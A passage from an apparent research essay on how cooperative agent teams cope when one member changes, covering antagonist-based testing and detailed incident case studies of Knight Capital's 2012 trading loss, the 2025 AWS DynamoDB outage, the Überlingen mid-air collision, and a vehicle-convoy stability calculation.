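Training finds a harmful antagonist but rarely the most harmful one, so the team's score with it is usually above the true worst case, and an unlucky policy update could still do more damage. Antagonists from a ready-made suite are even less likely to produce the worst case, because they learned to disrupt other teams. A developer could get closer to it by training a new antagonist against each version of the team, but this would take much longer, and different teams would no longer face the same test.

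Even an exact worst-case score is a poor measure of compatibility. The robot that always waits scores 2 points with the worst possible partner, which is the highest guaranteed score possible in the aisle, but it also scores only 2 points with a good new partner. A team can therefore pass every antagonist test and still be unable to work with the next versions of its members.

Passing one kind of test also does not predict the result of another. Li and colleagues found this in their study of 82,620 tests, and ROMANCE's results on the three-marine map show it particularly clearly.

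Phan and colleagues write that ARTS "cannot be used for verification", since a team that passes might still be faulty, and they call a team that passes a variety of test suites resilient "rather than correct". Even if a team gets through 100 independent episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This 3% limit applies only to the kind of substitute used in the test.

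RADAR's tests with unfamiliar but working agents come closer to a real update, although they replace half the team at once with agents trained from scratch. For a planned update, developers can test the new version itself, which is better than using either kind of substitute. They can put it in one position, then in two, and measure how much the team's performance drops each time. Antagonists are more useful for testing against breakdowns and attacks, because developers don't have a copy of the faulty agent in advance.

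## Documented cases in industry and safety-critical systems

Researchers can test a team by replacing one agent with a hostile one, but real systems also fail without warning, and investigators have reconstructed some of these failures minute by minute. These systems followed fixed programs or written rules instead of learned policies, but their parts still depended on each other to behave in particular ways. We can therefore check what happened when one part behaved differently, and how much of the damage came from how the other parts reacted.

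### Knight Capital: a server without the update

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router ran on eight servers. When a customer's order came in, a server sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, investigated how this router caused huge losses in one morning. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if something activated it.

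In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It planned to replace older code called Power Peg with new code, which reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The flag would now start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

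| Time on 1 August 2012 (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system begins to e-mail staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before trading starts, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers handle the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth sends orders without stopping. Senior staff see large positions building up. |
| During the next 45 minutes or so | Engineers look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg starts there too. |

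Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders but made over 4 million trades from them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

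The server that caused the trouble was the only one that hadn't changed. It ran the same software as the week before, but the flag now had a different purpose. Similarly, the robot with the slipped camera kept the same policy while its observations changed. The rest of Knight's system relied on every server to start the new code when it received the flag, so in practice the eighth server's behaviour had changed.

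If the servers shared the orders equally, the eighth did an eighth of the router's work, and Knight could probably have managed with the other seven, but the loss was far greater than that contribution. Part of Knight's system correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop trading.

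The engineers added to the damage by removing the new code. This is normally a sensible precaution, but the update was fine and the problem was that one server lacked it. The removal exposed every flagged order to the fault, which had previously affected perhaps one in eight. The SEC found that the removal worsened the problem but didn't say how much of the $460 million loss followed it, so we can't separate the direct loss from the loss caused by the response.

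The joint loss to everyone in the market is also uncertain. It differs from Knight's own loss because some of the money Knight lost went to other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and helped move the price by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

Knight followed one of the remedies for mixed versions, which is to install an update gradually and then activate it everywhere at once. This works only if someone confirms before activation that every machine has the new version. A new flag would also have been safer than a reused one, because a server without the update would probably have ignored it.

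### Amazon Web Services: an old plan applied late

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing services, including DynamoDB, a database, and EC2, which provides virtual servers. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two programs kept these directory entries up to date in Northern Virginia. The Planner regularly produced a new plan for distributing traffic among the machines. Three copies of the Enactor independently put the plans into effect, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

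Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the plan already in force. It made this check only once, at the start, which was enough as long as every Enactor finished quickly. On 19 October 2025, one didn't:

1. A slow Enactor checked its plan and began to work through the directory entries, with long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a fast Enactor applied the latest one to every entry.
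3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The fast Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just put into effect.
5. This left DynamoDB's main entry empty, and none of the Enactors could repair it because the plan they expected to replace no longer existed.

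The system had three Enactors for safety, but this failure could happen only with at least two of them. Similarly, a spare robot can block the aisle.

The clean-up would have run whether or not one Enactor was slow, so the empty directory entry counts as a direct loss. The response effect came later, when other services reacted to the database becoming unavailable and then to its return.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
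|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's entry becomes empty, and new connections fail. |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the directory as the source of the problem. |
| 2:25 am | They restore the entries. By 2:40, customers can connect to DynamoDB again. |
| 4:14 am | EC2 still can't start new virtual servers reliably. Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the machines that manage it. |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, begin to fail. |
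| 9:36 am | Engineers stop the load balancers' automatic removal of machines that seem unhealthy. |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 is working normally again. |
| 2:20 pm | The last container services recover, and AWS counts the event as over. |

The event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, but DynamoDB was back in less than three hours. About 80% of the disruption, measured by time, came after the original fault was gone. The share of the harm that came after it can't be calculated from this, because AWS gives no figures for customers' losses and different services failed at different times.

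### How the rest of AWS prolonged the outage

EC2 assigns each physical server to a manager through a lease, which the manager renews every few minutes. Renewal required DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. Virtual servers already running weren't affected, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a physical server that had no lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew an enormous number of leases at once. The work took so long that requests expired before the managers could complete them, which created more requests.

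For example, suppose a manager can process 100 requests a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 servers need leases at once, the first 1,000 get them in time and the other 4,000 requests expire. Those servers send new requests, but the manager first works through the 4,000 old ones, which takes 40 minutes. By then the new requests have expired too, and the manager can stay busy forever without issuing another lease. If engineers empty the queue and let in 1,000 requests at a time, the remaining servers all have leases 40 minutes later.

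These numbers are invented, but AWS's engineers used essentially the same remedy. They limited incoming work and restarted managers to clear their queues, and just over an hour later every server had a lease.

The load balancers then failed in a different way. EC2 was starting virtual servers again, but a backlog delayed their network settings, so some working machines failed their health checks. The health-check system removed these machines, returned them when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. The extra work slowed the checks, which led to the removal of still more capacity.

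Excluding a suspected member does harm when the suspicion is wrong, as in Murimi's experiment with traffic signals. AWS's load balancers could make this mistake with many machines at once because nothing limited how much capacity they could remove. AWS said it would add such a limit, test the lease managers' recovery, and limit incoming work according to queue length. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the original flaw.

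A smaller failure during the outage shows why it matters whether a faulty component stops or returns wrong results. AWS had designed its customer support site to keep working without an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, which is a crash fault. The system instead returned invalid responses, which is closer to a Byzantine fault, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

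InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region and prompted discussions about running systems in several regions or leaving the public cloud. Running in several regions would have helped only partly. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. However, some customers in every region could not run queries on Redshift, another AWS database, because a flaw made it rely on a service in Northern Virginia.

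### Überlingen: two crews, two rules

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate and issue opposite commands, one to climb and the other to descend. Each crew then relies on the other to obey. This timeline of what happened instead is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

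| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic. | TCAS warns of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly. | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend. TCAS commands a climb. | TCAS commands a descent. The crew obeys about two seconds later. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction. | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent. |
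| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb. | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either set of instructions would have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the initial TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In that case, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level.

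In the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the Tupolev's crew descended although TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed them to climb. Compared with both crews following TCAS, this departure was directly responsible for most of the loss of separation. The Boeing would have made its initial descent anyway. Only its faster descent was a response, because TCAS called for a higher rate when the original manoeuvres failed to separate the aircraft. The faster descent made things worse by reducing the difference in altitude, although we can't tell whether the aircraft would have missed each other without it.

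The Tupolev crew's action is harder to classify as a policy change. The BFU lists the crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS command as an immediate cause, but also criticises the rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual called the correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing crew's training gave TCAS priority. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned.

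The crews were therefore more like partners from different training runs than a team in which one member suddenly changed. Neither crew had practised responding to a controller who contradicted TCAS. The Boeing crew's simulator exercises didn't include this situation, and the Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS without any simulator or computer-based training.

Several other safeguards had failed before TCAS became necessary. The Zurich controller was working alone, dividing his attention between two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The Karlsruhe control centre received an automatic warning at 21:33:24, 25 seconds before the last moment at which a normal descent could have kept the prescribed distance between the aircraft. Controllers there tried to call Zurich 11 times but couldn't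 get through.

### New rules and new software for aircraft

In October 2002, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions. According to the FAA, ICAO adopted clearer procedures in March 2003, and they took effect that November. Under these procedures, crews should follow TCAS commands and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

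This remedy gives all crews the same convention. It doesn't help much when a crew ignores the convention anyway, so the software also needs a way to respond to a partner that does the wrong thing. The version of TCAS in both aircraft could reverse its commands, and tell the Boeing to climb, but only under strict conditions:

- the new direction had to promise a greater separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet
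- the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction already
- at least nine seconds had to have passed since the first command
- at least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less. They presumably ruled out a reversal here because the two aircraft were descending at nearly the same altitude. For the Boeing to be more than 100 feet above the Tupolev, one crew would have had to descend much faster than the other.

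Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. Eurocontrol's simulation suggested that the modification would have reversed the commands in time if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. A new version of TCAS that allowed more reversals appeared in June 2008.

The 100-foot condition is the same compromise as generous tit-for-tat, but in aviation, waiting for clear evidence can be fatal. At Überlingen, only 36 seconds passed between the first commands and the collision.

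A very similar failure had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS commanded a climb, but the crew kept descending. A DC-10 was also descending, on a command from its own TCAS. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. The Japanese investigators published their recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after the collision at Überlingen.

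### A convoy with a broken radio link

Vehicle convoys are useful for studying how a loss passes from one member to the next. A vehicle can follow another closely if it receives that vehicle's acceleration by radio, because it can then brake before its own sensors detect a shrinking gap. If the radio link fails, it has to rely on radar.

Suppose each car tries to keep a gap of h seconds, measured beyond the distance it leaves when standing still. It sets its own acceleration to

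f × (acceleration of the car ahead) + α × (gap in metres/h − own speed) + β × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The first term uses the radio, and f is the share of the other car's acceleration that it copies at once. The numbers α and β determine how strongly the car corrects its gap and its speed. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm with angular frequency ω, the ratio of this car's speed swings to the other's is the square root of

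[(α/h − fω²)² + β²ω²] / [(α/h − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²]

Swings never grow if this is at most 1 for every ω. Multiplying out and simplifying gives the condition

h ≥ 2(1 − f)/(α + 2β)

Engineers call a convoy that meets this condition *string stable*. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the gap must be at least 2 seconds without radio (f = 0). If the cars copy 80% of each other's acceleration, 0.4 seconds is enough. Gaps need to be longer in practice because the formula leaves out delays in engines, brakes and sensors.

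Suppose ten cars drive with gaps of 0.6 seconds, and the lead car's speed rises and falls every 14 seconds. A follower with a working link reduces the swing by 17%, while one that relies on radar increases it by 26%. The table shows what happens at the back of the convoy if the lead car's speed varies by 1 km/h either way.

| Followers without a link (out of nine) | Variation in the last car's speed |
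|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 km/h |
| 1 | 0.28 km/h |
| 3 | 0.66 km/h |
| 5 | 1.5 km/h |
| 9 | 8.2 km/h |

The convoy easily tolerates one broken link because the other cars smooth out the added variation. With five broken links, the swings grow instead of shrinking, and if all nine links fail, a barely noticeable change at the front becomes a serious slowdown at the back. Road tests of ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, which uses sensors but no radio link, have also found growing swings.

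Emergency braking is a separate danger. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 15 metres. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. If the follower starts to brake t seconds later, at a rate of b m/s², it needs a gap of at least

25t + 25²/(2b) − 25²/(2 × 8) metres

| | Link works (0.1 seconds' delay) | Radar only (0.5 seconds' delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal brakes (8 m/s²) | 2.5 metres | 12.5 metres |
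| Weaker brakes (6 m/s²) | 15.5 metres | 25.5 metres |

If the vehicles have equal brakes, the 15-metre gap is enough even without the radio. If the follower has weaker brakes, the gap is slightly too short and it hits the car ahead, even when its radio link works perfectly. If the follower has weaker brakes and no radio, the gap is more than 10 metres too short. Putting the vehicle with the weakest brakes at the front can reduce this risk, because no vehicle then has to stop faster than it can.

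A car that loses its link can also protect itself by dropping back to a gap of 2 seconds, or 50 metres. This takes about 18 seconds if it drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. The cars behind have to slow down with it but can keep their own short gaps. The convoy then takes up only 35 metres more road and gets through the fault safely.

### How well the cases fit Phan's claim

Phan starts with agents whose policies depend on how their partners behave. In all four cases, people designed that dependence. Engineers gave the Enactors a check that was valid only for a short time, and aviation authorities created the rule that crews should trust each other to follow TCAS. The cases therefore show that fixed rules can depend dangerously on how partners behave, but they don't show that learned policies do.

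This difference also affects repairs. AWS's engineers could find the outdated check in their program, and ICAO could rewrite its procedures. A convention that agents have learned isn't written down, so the agents' operators may discover what the team relied on only when the team fails.

The cases fit the argument's other steps unevenly:

| Case | Did a part change unexpectedly? | Did the loss exceed that part's contribution? | Did reactions make it worse? |
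|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | In effect, because the flag had a new purpose | Yes | Yes, when engineers removed the new code |
| AWS | Yes, one Enactor became very slow | Yes | Yes, for more than 11 hours |
| Überlingen | Doubtful, since each crew followed its own training | Yes | Probably |
| Convoy (calculated) | Yes, by assumption | Only if there is a crash | Usually not |

Knight Capital and AWS are good evidence that a small change can cause a loss far out of proportion to the work the changed part does, but weaker evidence of a whole system failing. Knight's seven other servers worked correctly until the engineers interfered, and virtual servers already running on EC2 stayed healthy throughout the outage. The loss at Überlingen was total, but the collision required an overworked controller, a missing warning and dead telephone lines as well as one crew's decision.

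We also can't use these cases to estimate how often partial change leads to disaster, because regulators and companies write long reports about failures that kill people or lose hundreds of millions of dollars, but rarely about a server that missed an update and did no harm. AWS called the interaction between its Enactors unlikely. The SEC would have investigated Knight's loss even if only one missed update in 10,000 led to a loss like it.

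All of these cases involved miscoordination, not mutual defection. The two crews had the same goal, and the parts within each of AWS's and Knight's systems were designed to serve a common goal. The other traders in Knight's case had their own interests, but they didn't abandon any cooperation with Knight. They traded at the prices Knight's orders had created.

The AWS outage comes closest to a social dilemma. When a request to start a virtual server fails, a customer may get one sooner by retrying immediately. If all customers do this, they add to the load that is causing the failures, and everyone waits longer. AWS limited requests during the recovery, which keeps retries from doing much harm. But its summary of the outage gives no figures on repeated requests, so it doesn't show whether this dilemma occurred.

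The AWS outage is the only recent case, and its components also followed fixed programs. Experiments on learning agents and language models, such as the fishery with one greedy member, are therefore closer to Phan's claim than any of these incidents, although no money or lives depended on them.

A deployed team of language models could provide a better case if its operator kept the right records. Suppose five models handle a company's orders and the operator upgrades one. The operator would need to log each model's version, the messages the models exchanged, and how many orders the team completed correctly. It would also need to run the old team on a sample of the same orders as a control. To measure the loss caused directly by the upgrade, it could run a simulation that combines the upgraded model's new actions with the other four models' earlier ones. If the models worked for separate companies,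 the log would also need to include each company's results.
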